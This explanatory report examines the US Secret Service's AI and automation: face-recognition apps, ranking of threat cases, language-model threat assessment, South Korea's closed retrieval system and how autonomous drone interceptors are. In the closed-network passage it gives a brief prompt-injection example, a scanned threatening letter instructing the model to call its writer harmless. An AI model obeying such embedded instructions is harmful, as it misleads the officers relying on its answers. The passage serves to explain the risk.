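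The department put the Mobile Fortify app into use before finishing the safeguards. The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists the app as a high-impact system already in operation. The same entry shows that ICE was still working on the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, officer training, fail-safe and appeals process, according to Biometric Update's *Secret Service tests mobile FRT app as federal biometric policing expands*.

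### Sentry and Helix

The Secret Service completed its agreement for the Sentry app on 18 May 2026, less than a month after a gunman opened fire at a dinner in Washington. An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingerprints and gets back a possible identity. The app runs on much of the same infrastructure as Mobile Fortify and searches many of the same databases, along with the State Department's passport photographs. Only 25 officers have it, all from the uniformed division in Washington that guards the White House and foreign embassies.

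An agency official described the pilot's limits to Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star. Officers must ask for consent in most cases. They scan a particular person rather than a crowd, and they must complete training and use other sources of information. The photographs and data they collect will not enter the databases that ICE searches. The official spoke anonymously, so these limits are much less firm than a published rule.

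Biometric Update found no privacy assessment for Sentry and no public record of its supplier, its match threshold, how long the Secret Service keeps the pictures or how someone could appeal against a wrong identification. A 2024 assessment of the service's face recognition says that its investigators do not use the technology to surveil the public, and that they must treat a result as a lead to check before acting. Scanning one consenting person is arguably not surveillance, and the officers with Sentry are not investigators, so the app may not break that commitment. But if the rule about leads does apply to Sentry, the Secret Service treats as a lead the same kind of result that ICE calls definitive, and the difference between the agencies would lie in policy rather than software.

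Scanning people one at a time means the service searches for fewer people, but it doesn't make each search more accurate. If Sentry's databases are as large as Mobile Fortify's and each of the 25 officers scans four people a day, the scans would require 20 billion comparisons a day. Checking 20,000 passers-by on camera against a list of 500 takes only 10 million.

Helix, a Secret Service surveillance system, is much closer to that camera. It combines surveillance video, face recognition and licence-plate data from protected sites, and its footage includes people on nearby streets and in parks. The service described Helix in a privacy assessment in the summer of 2026, the main public news about the agency's face recognition since the reports on Sentry. According to FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* (2026), the service says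 it runs face recognition only on "people of interest", whom its protective intelligence staff add to the system by hand. The assessment does not define the term precisely. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether attending a protest would be enough to make someone a person of interest.

The assessment says that false matches have wider consequences in a system like this one and that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated". People are unlikely to get access to their data, and they have no direct way to contest how the service uses it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought Helix was fairly modest for a surveillance system and noted that it keeps data for a relatively short time. He was more worried about the systems for which the department has published no assessment.

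### Whether the use will spread

Civil-liberties groups are less concerned about the 25-officer pilot itself than about what may follow it. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Bloomberg that the technology had already begun to spread and could lead to "a kind of checkpoint society". In November 2025 a coalition of groups had written to the Department of Homeland Security's privacy chief about Mobile Fortify. Their letter, which EPIC (2025) published, quoted the department's own description of face recognition as "inherently privacy sensitive".

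The history of Mobile Fortify supports Wessler. The technology went from ports of entry to the Border Patrol, then to ICE, and its infrastructure now serves the Secret Service. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that local police working with ICE have a similar app, which compares faces with more than 250 million government records and stores the photographs for 15 years. The officers likely to use it belong to a programme that includes about 1,300 police agencies. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June 2026 that his department had used face recognition on protesters and had identified people at protests in Newark who had also been at protests in Oregon.

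The Secret Service's own history is more mixed. In 2018 it tested face recognition on cameras around the White House, using a small gallery of employees who had volunteered. In *Secret Service Announces Test of Face Recognition System Around White House*, the ACLU accepted that protecting the president was vital but worried about tracking people in public places. After six months of collecting data, the service decided not to use the system and deleted the pictures. But Helix grew out of the same camera network, according to HSToday's *DHS Privacy Assessment Reveals Scope of Secret Service HELIX Surveillance System*. A government document already listed it under its new name in April 2025. So the service can abandon a tool, but the ACLU was right to expect this one to come back.

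The agency's deputy director, Matthew Quinn, said in reply that it had investigated 40 per cent more threats than in the same period of 2025, and that it must balance new technology with privacy and civil liberties. The rise in threats is a good reason to want better identification, but it does not address Wessler's worry, because a growing threat is also the most likely reason for expanding the pilot. The promised limits could address it, if they hold.

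A technical limit stops an officer even when he wants to break the rule, while a policy limit works only if he obeys it. Most of the limits the service has promised are policy limits, judging by what it has disclosed.

| Promise | What enforces it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only 25 officers have Sentry | Access to the app, probably a technical limit | A decision to give it to more officers |
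| Officers ask for consent in most cases | Policy | An officer who doesn't ask, or a broad exception |
| Sentry scans one person at a time | Policy, as far as anyone outside can tell | Scanning a line of protesters one by one |
| Officers check other sources too | Policy and training | An officer in a hurry |
| Sentry's data stays out of ICE's searches | Not disclosed | A new connection between databases |
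| Helix looks only for people of interest | Partly technical, since a search cannot find a face that isn't in the gallery | Adding more names, or a larger gallery |
| Helix logs certain activity | Technical for the log, policy for its review | Nobody reading the log |

Even the technical limits are mostly a form of operator control, since the service can usually change them whenever it likes.

The promise to keep Sentry's data away from ICE matters most to anyone who fears the app's spread, but it is also the hardest to trust because the two apps share so much infrastructure. An agency may not know who can access its pictures. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) describes an inspector general's audit which found that a supplier of identity-checking machines at US airports could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the Transportation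 Security Administration's knowledge. The Secret Service could let an outside auditor test its promise by photographing a volunteer with Sentry and checking whether that picture turned up on an ICE officer's phone.

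## Assessing threats and searching protective files

A name from a face search is useful to the Secret Service mainly because it leads to a file in a database called the Protective Threat Management System. The database records spoken, written and electronic threats against presidents, candidates, foreign leaders and their families, along with bomb hoaxes and flights through restricted airspace, according to Nextgov's *Secret Service's New Threat Tracker Underway* (2016). A person's entry can include criminal record, education, military service, immigration status and health history. Agents treat this information as leads to investigate.

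The evidence on procedures and workload comes from protective services, while the evidence on how well software assesses threats comes from research on terrorism, online abuse and school shootings.

### From a tip to a case

The Secret Service gets tips from police forces, other government agencies, worried relatives, members of the public and analysis of social media. Officials said in CBS News' *Secret Service warns of sharp rise in threat levels* (2026) that most threats now begin online rather than in handwritten letters. The agency treats each threat as potentially credible until investigators have judged the person's intent and ability.

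Suppose the vice president is visiting Cleveland on Friday, and a man there posts that he will be waiting for him. After checking the man against its database, the service triages the case, deciding how soon agents should look at it. With the visit on Friday, this case goes near the top of the list. If the usual record searches and interviews suggest that the man was drunk and has no weapon, agents may close the case.

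If agents are still worried, they follow up, sometimes with a mental-health intervention. Officials said in July 2026 that the service had carried out nearly ten times as many of these interventions as in the previous year. Some put people in hospital, with or without their consent, and in others agents worked with relatives and doctors to calm a crisis. The service also now tries to locate people who have made threats or who appear in earlier cases, which can lead agents to visit someone years after a file was opened. It tries to work out whether these people are travelling towards Washington or another protected site.

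The roughly 10,000 threat cases that the service has reported since January 2026 cover everyone it protects. Curran told CBS News that threats against full-time protectees, a smaller group, were up "just over 40%" on last year. GAO's *Protection Policies Should be Consistently Updated to Better Ensure Protectee Safety* (2026) explains that the service guards visiting heads of state only while they are in the country, and major candidates at designated campaign events. So one cannot calculate last year's total by applying that percentage to the 10,000 cases.

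In July, officials separately reported that protective intelligence cases as a whole had risen by nearly 40 per cent. That increase does apply to the 10,000 cases, and it implies a little over 7,000 in the same months of 2025.

The total was probably out of date when Curran repeated it in October. Up to July, the service was getting about 50 new cases a day. Unless that rate had slowed sharply, the total would have passed 13,000 by October.

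### Ranking, linking and summarising

Kraft, the service's AI chief, mostly wants software to help with the reading. He told Nextgov/FCW that staff struggle to absorb all the information they receive, and that it would be "a huge win" if AI could highlight what they should look at. Besides linking scattered information, he wants it to help investigate and monitor threats, according to Graham. The service has said much less about which of these jobs its software already does.

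The simplest use of AI is to rank new cases so that agents see the most worrying ones first. The FBI's deputy director said in CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* that the bureau is turning to AI to identify threats and act on them faster, though this is the bureau's account of its own tool. Curran says the Secret Service investigates "each and every threat", so a low rank should only delay a case. But with 50 new cases a day, a case at the bottom may wait so long that the service has in effect dismissed it.

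A ranking system also needs a rule for when a person steps in. In his interview with Federal News Network, Kraft proposes defining in advance what the software must flag for review, and training staff so that there is no ambiguity when a decision reaches them. A rule such as "flag any post that names a protectee, a date and a place" is easy to apply and would catch the man in Cleveland, but it would miss someone who buys a rifle and posts nothing.

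The service does not wait for explicit threats. It credits a relative's tip as a key factor in uncovering an alleged plot against a martial-arts event at the White House. The relative had noticed online statements, odd behaviour and a growing collection of weapons. Software that read only the posts would probably have missed the behaviour and the weapons.

Software can also link records. The man in Cleveland may appear in one database under his full name, in another under a nickname and in a third only by his number plate. The software compares details such as names, birth dates and addresses, and joins the records that probably belong to one person. As with faces, someone has to decide how close a match must be. Agents could miss the threat he made against a governor five years ago if the rule is too strict, or find another man's criminal record in his file if it is too loose.

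Correct links can also do harm. The Secret Service's privacy assessment of Helix acknowledges that linking video, faces and number plates increases the effect on privacy "beyond the original collections", as FedScoop reported. One picture of a woman in a park near the White House reveals very little, but a year of linked pictures could show that she comes to every protest.

The third job is summarising. A language model can reduce a 300-page file to one page in seconds, which would probably save investigators more time than anything else on Kraft's list. Summarising also produces the errors that are hardest to spot. A summary might mention that the man threatened a mayor but leave out that police later traced the message to his brother, and an agent who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission. The safest use is to help agents find documents in a file, while they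 still read the original of any that could change the outcome.

### Why most alerts would be false

Very few people who make threats go on to attack anyone, which limits what any ranking tool can do. If 10 of 10,000 cases involved someone who would attack, the base rate, or the share of real cases among all cases, would be 0.1 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, since the true rate is unknown.

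A tool's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity flags 9 of the 10 real cases and 5 per cent of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. A more sensitive tool, or the same tool with a lower threshold, might have 99 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity.

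| | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 99% sensitivity, 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Real cases missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless cases flagged | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Chance that a flagged case is real | 1 in 57 | 1 in 203 |
| Chance that an unflagged case is real | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 80,000 |

Even with the first tool, 98 per cent of the people flagged are harmless. The tool would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless cases for half of its flags to be right.

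The flag is still a good reason to read a file sooner, even though it is very weak evidence that someone is an assassin. Agents who started with the flagged cases would reach nine of the ten attackers after opening about a twentieth of the files.

The choice between the two tools depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If every flagged case takes ten hours to investigate, the second tool creates about 15,000 extra hours of work, enough for eight or nine people for a year, and the service can expect to catch 0.9 more attackers. An agency with about 8,000 employees would surely accept the extra work, because a missed attacker may kill the protectee or people nearby, as the gunman in Butler killed a member of the crowd.

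Most of the harm falls on the extra 1,500 harmless people, and its severity depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst rereads the file and closes it, those people lose very little. If agents question their employers and doctors, some may lose their jobs, and at worst, someone harmless is held in a psychiatric ward against her will. The more sensitive tool is therefore reasonable when a flag leads only to another look at the file, but much harder to defend when it leads straight to a visit.

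A false alarm can also make the next one more likely. Once agents have opened a file on a harmless woman, the next complaint about her matches a name in the database. She then looks like a repeat case, even though the match shows only that someone has reported her before.

Checking in several stages helps a great deal. Suppose agents interview everyone the first tool flags, and their judgement also has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. About 8 real cases and 25 false ones would remain, so roughly one suspect in four would be dangerous, but the agents would also have wrongly cleared one more attacker. This calculation assumes that the interview and the software make independent mistakes. An agent who has already seen a high score may find the person's answers more sinister than they are, in which case the second check adds much less.

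Nobody could measure the tool's sensitivity well either. CBS News counts three known attempts on Trump's life in two and a half years, which is far too few to test software on. Even if a tool had caught nine attackers out of ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Prevention makes sensitivity even harder to measure, because when agents get a man into hospital and he never attacks anyone, they can't tell whether they stopped an assassination or frightened a harmless person.

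### Tests of language models

Human assessors reading the same file often disagree about how dangerous someone is. Structured threat assessment is meant to reduce this disagreement by having assessors work through a fixed list of warning signs before making an overall judgement, instead of relying on a general impression. In a published case study, ChatGPT-4o coded one widely used list for terrorist violence, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), alongside expert raters, and its results were highly consistent across repeated runs. That is encouraging, but a case study can't show how often the model would be right across thousands of files.

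In a doctoral dissertation, Riedman tested six language models on school-shooting threats and compared them with human experts. The scenarios were fictitious but drew on 1,000 real threats, out of the roughly 100,000 that American schools receive each year. He concluded that ChatGPT can help reduce unwanted variation between assessors.

Consistency is valuable because how seriously a service treats a threat shouldn't depend on who is on duty. But a model can be consistently wrong. One human assessor may catch what another missed, whereas field offices that all use the same model will miss the same attackers.

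The highest accuracy figures come from simpler software. For *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025) collected 839 quotations by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians from Wikiquote. They converted each quotation into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a classifier on most of the quotations and tested it on the rest, ten times with different splits. The classifier correctly detected attitudes linked to extremism 81 per cent of the time and those linked to terrorism 97 per cent.

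Those results would probably not hold for a threat database. Wikiquote collects memorable remarks by well-known people, and a politician's speech is easy to tell from a terrorist's manifesto, but the Secret Service has to work out which angry strangers are dangerous. Even if the classifier still got 97 per cent of both attackers and harmless people right, it would flag about 300 harmless people among the 10,000, or about 30 for every attacker.

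Other research shows that even defining a threat is hard. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) labels "Hang the traitors" as political violence, and has separate categories for satire and for jokes that celebrate violence without meaning it. The label also depends on who is writing. A post about deploying the US military does not count when an ordinary user writes it, because that user has no power to deploy it, but the same post from the president might. This resembles the Secret Service's question about ability. However, the labels describe posts, and "Hang the traitors" could come from a bored teenager or from someone preparing an attack.

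In *Hostility Detection in UK Politics*, Pandya, Jin and colleagues (2024) come closer to a protective service's work because they studied posts aimed at British members of parliament. They tested whether language models could detect hostility and identify whether it targeted the politician's race, gender or religion. But a protective service that treated hostility as a threat would mostly investigate harmless people who are rude about politicians, and it could miss an attacker who had been polite.

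Language models may also treat people differently because of their demographic group. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) gave models a questionnaire about violent conflicts and had them answer as people from different groups. The answers varied considerably between groups and between models, and some patterns contradicted criminologists' findings. The study didn't ask models to assess real threats, so it can't show that they would do so unfairly. But it does suggest a simple test for any service that buys a model, which is to change the name and ethnicity in a file and see whether the threat score changes.

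None of these tests used a protective service's cases. Newer models may well do better at recognising sarcasm or slang, but they still can't find facts that aren't in the text, such as whether the writer has just bought a gun. A researcher on Charles Darwin University's *Can ChatGPT flag potential terrorists?* project, which applied ChatGPT to extremists' writing, said such models so far have "investigative but not evidential value". This seems about right for protective work. Agents can use a model's score to decide where to look, but they would need evidence of their own before acting against anyone.

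### South Korea's closed system

Since February 2026, South Korea's Presidential Security Service has used language models to search its own records. When an officer types a question, the software searches decades of internal documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Staff can use the system to analyse risks at an event site, look up laws and internal rules, and translate or summarise documents, according to 윤's *‘AI 경호 시대’ 연 대통령 경호처…생성형 AI 전격 도입*.

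The service says that this design minimizes invented answers and makes the system more reliable. 서 attributes the same claim to the service, and neither account includes an error rate or an independent test. The claim is plausible because a model given the right page is less likely to invent an answer, and an officer can check the answer against the cited document.

Checking the citation doesn't catch every error, though. Suppose an officer asks which gate the president's car should use at a concert hall. The search finds a survey from 2022 and misses a newer one, which records that builders have since blocked the gate recommended in the first. The answer is wrong, but an officer who opens the cited survey will find that it supports the answer.

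Old documents are a problem in protective services. GAO found that the US Secret Service had not reviewed or updated eight of its 22 protection policies within the required four years. Its agreement with the State Department on who secures what during foreign travel dates from 1991. A search system built on those files could give an agent bad advice even if it quoted every rule accurately.

Small error rates add up when a plan depends on many answers. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a plan that uses 20 answers has a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistake. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Officers will catch some of the mistakes when they walk the site, which is a good reason to continue site visits.

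The Korean service put the system on an internal network with no physical connection to the internet. This protects the files from hackers who could reach them only through the internet, and it keeps officers' questions off an outside company's servers. The questions can be as sensitive as the files, because anyone who saw a week of queries about one hotel could guess that the president was about to stay there.

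The US Secret Service spent $50,000 on Microsoft Azure and OpenAI cloud services but would not disclose what for, according to 404 Media's *The Secret Service Spent $50,000 on OpenAI and Won't Say Why*. The agency may never have put a protective file on them. A cloud service can be well protected, but its customer has to trust the supplier's security as well as its own.

Isolating the system doesn't make its answers correct, and it may make some worse. Someone has to carry each new law, document and software update into the network, and until they do, the system works from old material. Imported documents can also contain instructions to the model. For example, a threatening letter that staff scan in might include an instruction to describe its writer as harmless. On a closed network, the model can't send the writer any secrets, but it could still mislead an officer who asks about him.

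Isolation also does not stop people who already have access. An officer can photograph the screen, and an official can search the files for private reasons, as easily as on any other network. A closed network also shuts out auditors unless the service lets them in. Isolation therefore gives the operator good control against outsiders but provides no legal control over the operator.

The closed network also depends on staff staying inside it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in June 2026 that US Secret Service officers and agents had used personal or unapproved devices despite policies against this. An expert it quoted asked what the approved tools had lacked. The same could happen in Seoul if the internal chatbot is much worse than the one on an officer's phone. He might type tomorrow's route into the phone to get a better translation, and the closed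 network would not stop him.

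## Stopping drones and the use of force

An officer who sees a drone flying towards the president may have less than a minute to decide whether to stop it. Waiting could be fatal if the drone is carrying explosives, but bringing it down over a crowd could hurt people needlessly if it belongs to a television crew. Secret Service Director Curran warned Congress in April 2026 that adversaries were increasingly looking to use drones against US leaders, according to Nextgov's *Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says* (2026).

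Some of the evidence in this section is about the Secret Service and comes from journalists, an inspector general and Congress. The rest comes from the military, stadium security and the company that makes the service's interceptor. The calculations are illustrative.

### From detection to interception

A counter-drone system has to detect, track and identify a drone. A person or a preset rule then determines whether to stop it and, if so, the system jams, catches or destroys it.

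Detecting drones usually takes several kinds of sensor, because each has blind spots. According to GAO, these include radar, infrared devices that detect heat, microphones that pick up the sound of the motors, and receivers that detect signals from the remote control. Radar has trouble identifying low drones behind buildings and trees, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MARCUS Counters National Security Threats from Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A receiver can't detect a drone that follows a preset GPS route and sends no signals. The airspace over the White House is closed to almost all aircraft, but in 2015 a quadcopter two feet across crashed into a tree on the South Lawn, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

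A broken ethernet cable caused the Secret Service's worst known detection failure. Before the shooting in Butler, Thomas Crooks flew a drone for more than eight minutes without the service noticing, according to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*. The cable had put the counter-drone system out of order, and its only operator spent hours working on the fault. He had received 20 minutes of informal training and had not tested the equipment the day before, although policy required it. A counter-drone operator told the House task force on the attack that he did not know how to fly a drone and knew of no certification that the job required. Fortune's *GAO finds Secret Service left drone threats unaddressed before Trump assassination attempt* (2026) reported that GAO later criticised the service's response to earlier drone incidents.

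Eight minutes might have been long enough for officers to find Crooks on the ground. A spare cable might have helped that day, but a more autonomous interceptor would have made no difference.

Tracking joins separate sightings into one path, which gives the drone's speed and direction. If a drone passes behind a building, the system may lose it or confuse it with a bird that comes out the other side. If it confuses them, an interceptor following the track will chase the bird.

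Classification is harder, because the system must establish what the object is and whether it is dangerous. Software can compare its size, shape and movement with those of known drones, but none of these reveals what the pilot intends. CBN News' *Small Drones, Growing Threat* reports that authorities seized more than 700 drones in the 11 US host cities of the 2026 World Cup, and that officials say none carried a weapon. Finding none in 700 is consistent with a true share of armed drones of up to about 0.4 per cent.

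Suppose one intruding drone in a thousand is armed, and software classifies both armed and harmless drones correctly 99 per cent of the time. About ten of every eleven drones it flags as armed will be harmless. Most flagged threat files are false alarms for the same reason, but agents can investigate a file before acting on it. Aaron Snyder, who heads the FBI's counter-drone unit, told CBN News that the best way to learn a pilot's intent is to send officers to talk to him. That takes minutes, so a guard who has only seconds must often stop a drone without knowing its purpose. Most of the drones he stops will be harmless, so he needs a method that is safe to use on them.

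### Jamming, nets and bullets

Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which can make the drone land or fly home, according to GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies*. It can also disrupt phones, emergency radios and air traffic control, according to Dayton Daily News' *Nets and high-tech hijackings*. *Playbook or Rental?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that friendly signals already crowd the airwaves at stadiums and that a jammed drone still has to come down somewhere.

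A drone on a preset route has no radio link to detect or jam, so radio detection and jamming both fail against it. A service that relies on both therefore has much less protection than two independent layers would give. Fortem Technologies, which makes the Secret Service's interceptor, claims that most drones flown by terrorists are of this kind, but it has an interest in that claim because it sells an alternative to jamming.

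A net captures the drone intact and lets the interceptor carry it away. But the net can miss, and a drone too heavy to tow has to come down by parachute. Fortem says the slow descent allows ample time to clear the ground below, which seems optimistic for a packed stadium.

Bullets, lasers and missiles can stop drones that are too big or too fast for a net. But debris falling on a crowd may injure the people the guards are trying to protect, and a stray round or beam could hit a passing aircraft. Despite these risks, the Department of Homeland Security's recent tests of counter-drone equipment focused mainly on kinetic interception, which means stopping a drone by physical impact (Brest, 2026, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*). Some writers also count nets as kinetic.

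### Stopping the wrong drone

The Secret Service jammed a drone and brought it down at the Army-Navy football game in Baltimore in December 2025, CBS News reported. The president and members of Congress were at the game. Officials had closed the airspace within two nautical miles of the stadium, up to 2,000 feet, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Seven agencies and police forces were to monitor the airspace, according to WTOP's *Federal officials declare M&T Bank Stadium a no-drone zone for Army-Navy Game*.

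Unnamed sources have since claimed that the drone belonged to the Secret Service, but this remains unconfirmed. RedState, a conservative website, relays the allegation from RealClearPolitics in *Secret Service No. 2 Just Resigned* (2026). One source said a "trigger happy" tactical unit had failed to check with the team flying the drone. The drone reportedly fell on or near an interstate highway. According to STL.News, the service had not answered RealClearPolitics' questions about its drone programme before publication.

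A similar mistake happened in Texas in February 2026, when the US military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). The agencies' joint statement called the drone "seemingly threatening", according to The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone*. Aviation authorities then closed more of the surrounding airspace, so the error also affected lawful aircraft that were not involved.

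In November 2026, officials at the same Baltimore stadium briefly stopped a professional football game because of a drone that was filming it for television (Gardner, 2026, *Drone that paused Ravens game was part of the broadcast*). Pausing a game is a much less serious mistake than firing a laser.

A friendly drone can be the same model as a hostile one, so better cameras alone would not have prevented these errors. The system needs an up-to-date list of authorised drones and a way to recognise them in the air. This will matter more as protective services fly more drones of their own. The Secret Service already keeps small unarmed drones in four weatherproof boxes on a building next to the White House, and officers send them up to look at possible threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* (2026).

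### How much the interceptor does without a person

The Secret Service demonstrated its interceptor drone to a television crew in October 2026. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* records an operator calling out "Locked" once the interceptor had fixed on its target. The interceptor then chased the target drone, caught it in a net and carried it towards a safe area chosen beforehand. STL.News identifies the interceptor as Fortem's DroneHunter.

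According to Fortem, once the interceptor has locked onto a drone, it can first follow the drone and send back pictures. If its own radar shows that the target is smaller or slower, it attacks, nets the target and tows it away on a tether. If the target is larger or faster, the interceptor moves between the target and the point it is defending, then fires a net as the target arrives. Either the software or a person can choose among these modes.

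Published accounts differ on how much human approval Fortem's DroneHunter interceptor needs, perhaps because the product has changed. In Avionics International's *Fortem's F700 DroneHunter* (2020), a Fortem representative said that the design was fully autonomous but that a person still had to authorise each shot. A Fortem manager told Janes that in the US Army's version, an operator gives the command, the interceptor makes the capture by itself and the operator can call it back. Fortem's website now calls the interceptor "fully autonomous". It can launch by itself or wait for permission from an operations centre, and a person can take manual control at any time.

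The DroneHunter can do almost everything without a person, from launch to tow-away. How much the Secret Service lets it do on its own is not public. An operator was watching during the demonstration, but it is unclear whether the DroneHunter needed his approval to fire its net. If approval is only a setting, the service can change it without buying a new machine, and outsiders might not know.

How well the interceptor works is also uncertain. Fortem claims more than 4,500 captures and says only 15 per cent of targets evade the first shot. According to RedState, RealClearPolitics reported that technical problems had prevented or delayed the service's full use of it. Matthew Quinn, who led the service's drone programme as deputy director, had been a senior vice-president at Fortem before he rejoined the service in May 2025. He announced his resignation in October 2026 and denies any conflict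 of interest. An independent test with drones that Fortem had not chosen would be better evidence than the company's figures or a demonstration for television.

### How many seconds a person has

The time available for a human decision is

distance ÷ speed − identification time − interception time.

Suppose the sensors detect a drone 1,000 metres away, flying at 20 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If identification takes 10 seconds and interception takes 15, a person has 25 seconds to decide. At 40 metres a second, the drone arrives in 25 seconds, which leaves the person no time to decide.

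| Drones | Detected at | Speed | Time until arrival | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 m | 20 m/s | 50 s | 25 s |
| 1 | 1,000 m | 40 m/s | 25 s | None |
| 1 | 2,000 m | 40 m/s | 50 s | 25 s |
| 10 | 1,000 m | 20 m/s | 50 s | 2.5 s each |

These figures are generous because they are based on the interceptor catching the drone just as it reaches the protectee, which is too late if the drone carries a bomb. If the guards have to stop it 200 metres away, the 25 seconds in the first row fall to 15.

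The last row assumes that software identifies all ten drones at once, that ten interceptors fly together and that one person decides about each drone separately. That person could spend the full 25 seconds on a single decision about the whole group, but might then order an attack on a broadcaster's drone that had strayed into it.

A more capable system can increase operators' control by giving them more time to decide, although faster threats are often cited as a reason to remove them from the decision. Detecting the faster drone at 2,000 metres restores the full 25 seconds. Software that identifies a drone in 2 seconds instead of 10 adds another 8.

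The service can also save time by having the interceptor launch automatically at the moment of detection and follow the drone while an officer decides whether to authorise the net. If 12 of the 15 seconds of interception are spent flying and 3 are spent aiming and firing, the officer then has 37 seconds to decide against the slower drone and 12 against the faster one. An interceptor chasing a false alarm could collide with a police helicopter, but an early launch is much easier to reverse than a shot.

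Keeping drones far away helps most of all. Matt Sloane, whose company makes software for public-safety drones, told the Los Angeles Times that a drone close enough to the White House to need stopping has "already gotten too far".

### Swarms

More seconds help only if the service has enough interceptors. "I'd love to tell you the swarm problem is solved. It's not," Quinn told CBS News. He added that the White House was the safest place on Earth, but gave no evidence that outsiders could use to judge that claim.

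Fortem's figures show why swarms are so difficult to stop. If each of ten drones has a 15 per cent chance of evading its interceptor's only shot, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 80 per cent. A second shot at each drone that escapes, with the same odds, still leaves a chance of about 20 per cent.

The drones arrive in 50 seconds and Fortem says reloading takes up to three minutes, so reloading would not help. Fortem proposes placing many interceptors around a city, each locking on to a different target. That is a reasonable design, but when Unmanned Airspace published *DroneHunter F700 upgraded to defeat faster, larger Russian drones*, the company had made no specific claims about how the interceptor performs against swarms. An attacker could also send cheap decoys first to use up the nets.

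### Approval, veto and advance authority

A service can give a person one of three roles in the use of force. Under human authorisation, a named person approves each action before the system takes it. Under supervision with a veto, the system acts unless someone stops it. With advance authority, an official decides beforehand where, when and against what kind of target the system may act alone.

| | Approval of each action | Supervision with a veto | Advance authority |
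|---|---|---|---|
| How long the system waits | Until someone answers | Briefly or not at all | Not at all |
| If the officer is distracted | The drone gets through | The system fires | The system fires |
| What the operator gives up | Speed | The need for anyone to agree | Human judgement about the particular drone |

Approval and veto lead to similar results when the officer is paying attention, but very different ones when he is not. In the earlier example of a thousand intruding drones, one is armed and the software wrongly calls ten harmless ones armed. If the officer fails to respond in time to one alert in five and otherwise decides correctly, a system that needs his approval lets through an average of 0.2 armed drones, while a system he can only veto attacks an average of two harmless ones.

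Losing two harmless drones to stop 0.2 attacks is almost certainly worth it if the system uses nets, but it may not be if the system uses a weapon that scatters debris over a crowd. The case for a veto therefore depends on the weapon as well as the speed of the threat. It also depends on whether the officer has time to use the veto. Against ten drones, he would have only 2.5 seconds for each, or less if the system did not wait for him.

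Advance authority is fastest, and its safety depends on how narrow the limits are. The closed airspace around the Army-Navy game had a fixed area and fixed hours, but those limits alone would be too broad for a machine acting by itself, since the service's own drones might be inside them. A better rule would also let the machine target only small uncrewed aircraft that are not on the authorised list, and use only nets.

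The area could also be much smaller. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes about three minutes to cover two nautical miles. If the sensors can detect it at that distance, a person has plenty of time to approve the shot. On the figures used above, there is no longer time for approval once a drone is within 500 metres. The machine could therefore need permission for anything it detects further out, and act alone only on a drone that first appears closer, perhaps from a nearby roof.

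Advance authority may be easier to supervise from outside in one respect, because a lawyer or auditor can read a written rule before anyone uses it, while nobody can review an officer's two-second decision until afterward. But if an official quietly extended the rule to cover news drones filming a protest near the president's residence, the system would bring them all down, and no officer would have a chance to refuse.

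### What the law allows

The Secret Service's power to stop drones comes from a federal statute, 6 U.S.C. 124n. Without this authority, intercepting a drone's signals or seizing it in flight could break other federal laws, including those on wiretapping and aircraft piracy. The statute lets the Department of Homeland Security authorise its personnel to track, disrupt and seize drones that pose a credible threat to protected places and events, and to use reasonable force against them. It does not appear to limit how much of this a machine may do by itself.

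Congress amended these powers in the SAFER SKIES Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill (The Droning Company, *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law*, 2025). The Secret Service already had counter-drone authority. The main change is that state and local police can have it too (DroneXL, 2025). The act gave the government 180 days to write regulations for them.

The department's authority probably expires on 30 September 2031, since two specialist sources, AAAE's *Airport Alert* (from an association of airport executives) and C-UAS Hub, both give that exact date. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) gives 2028. Authority for state and local agencies expires on 31 December 2031, according to the two specialist sources.

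An expiry date gives Congress some legal control, because Congress has to revisit the powers or let them lapse. But the act also increases the number of agencies that may bring down a drone near a protectee. Unless those agencies share one list of friendly drones and agree on who gives the order, mistakes like the one in Texas will probably become more common.

The US military has a more explicit policy on autonomy. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must give some autonomous weapons a special review, but the directive exempts certain supervised systems that defend a fixed site against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An interceptor guarding the White House under a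 human veto would resemble these exempt systems.

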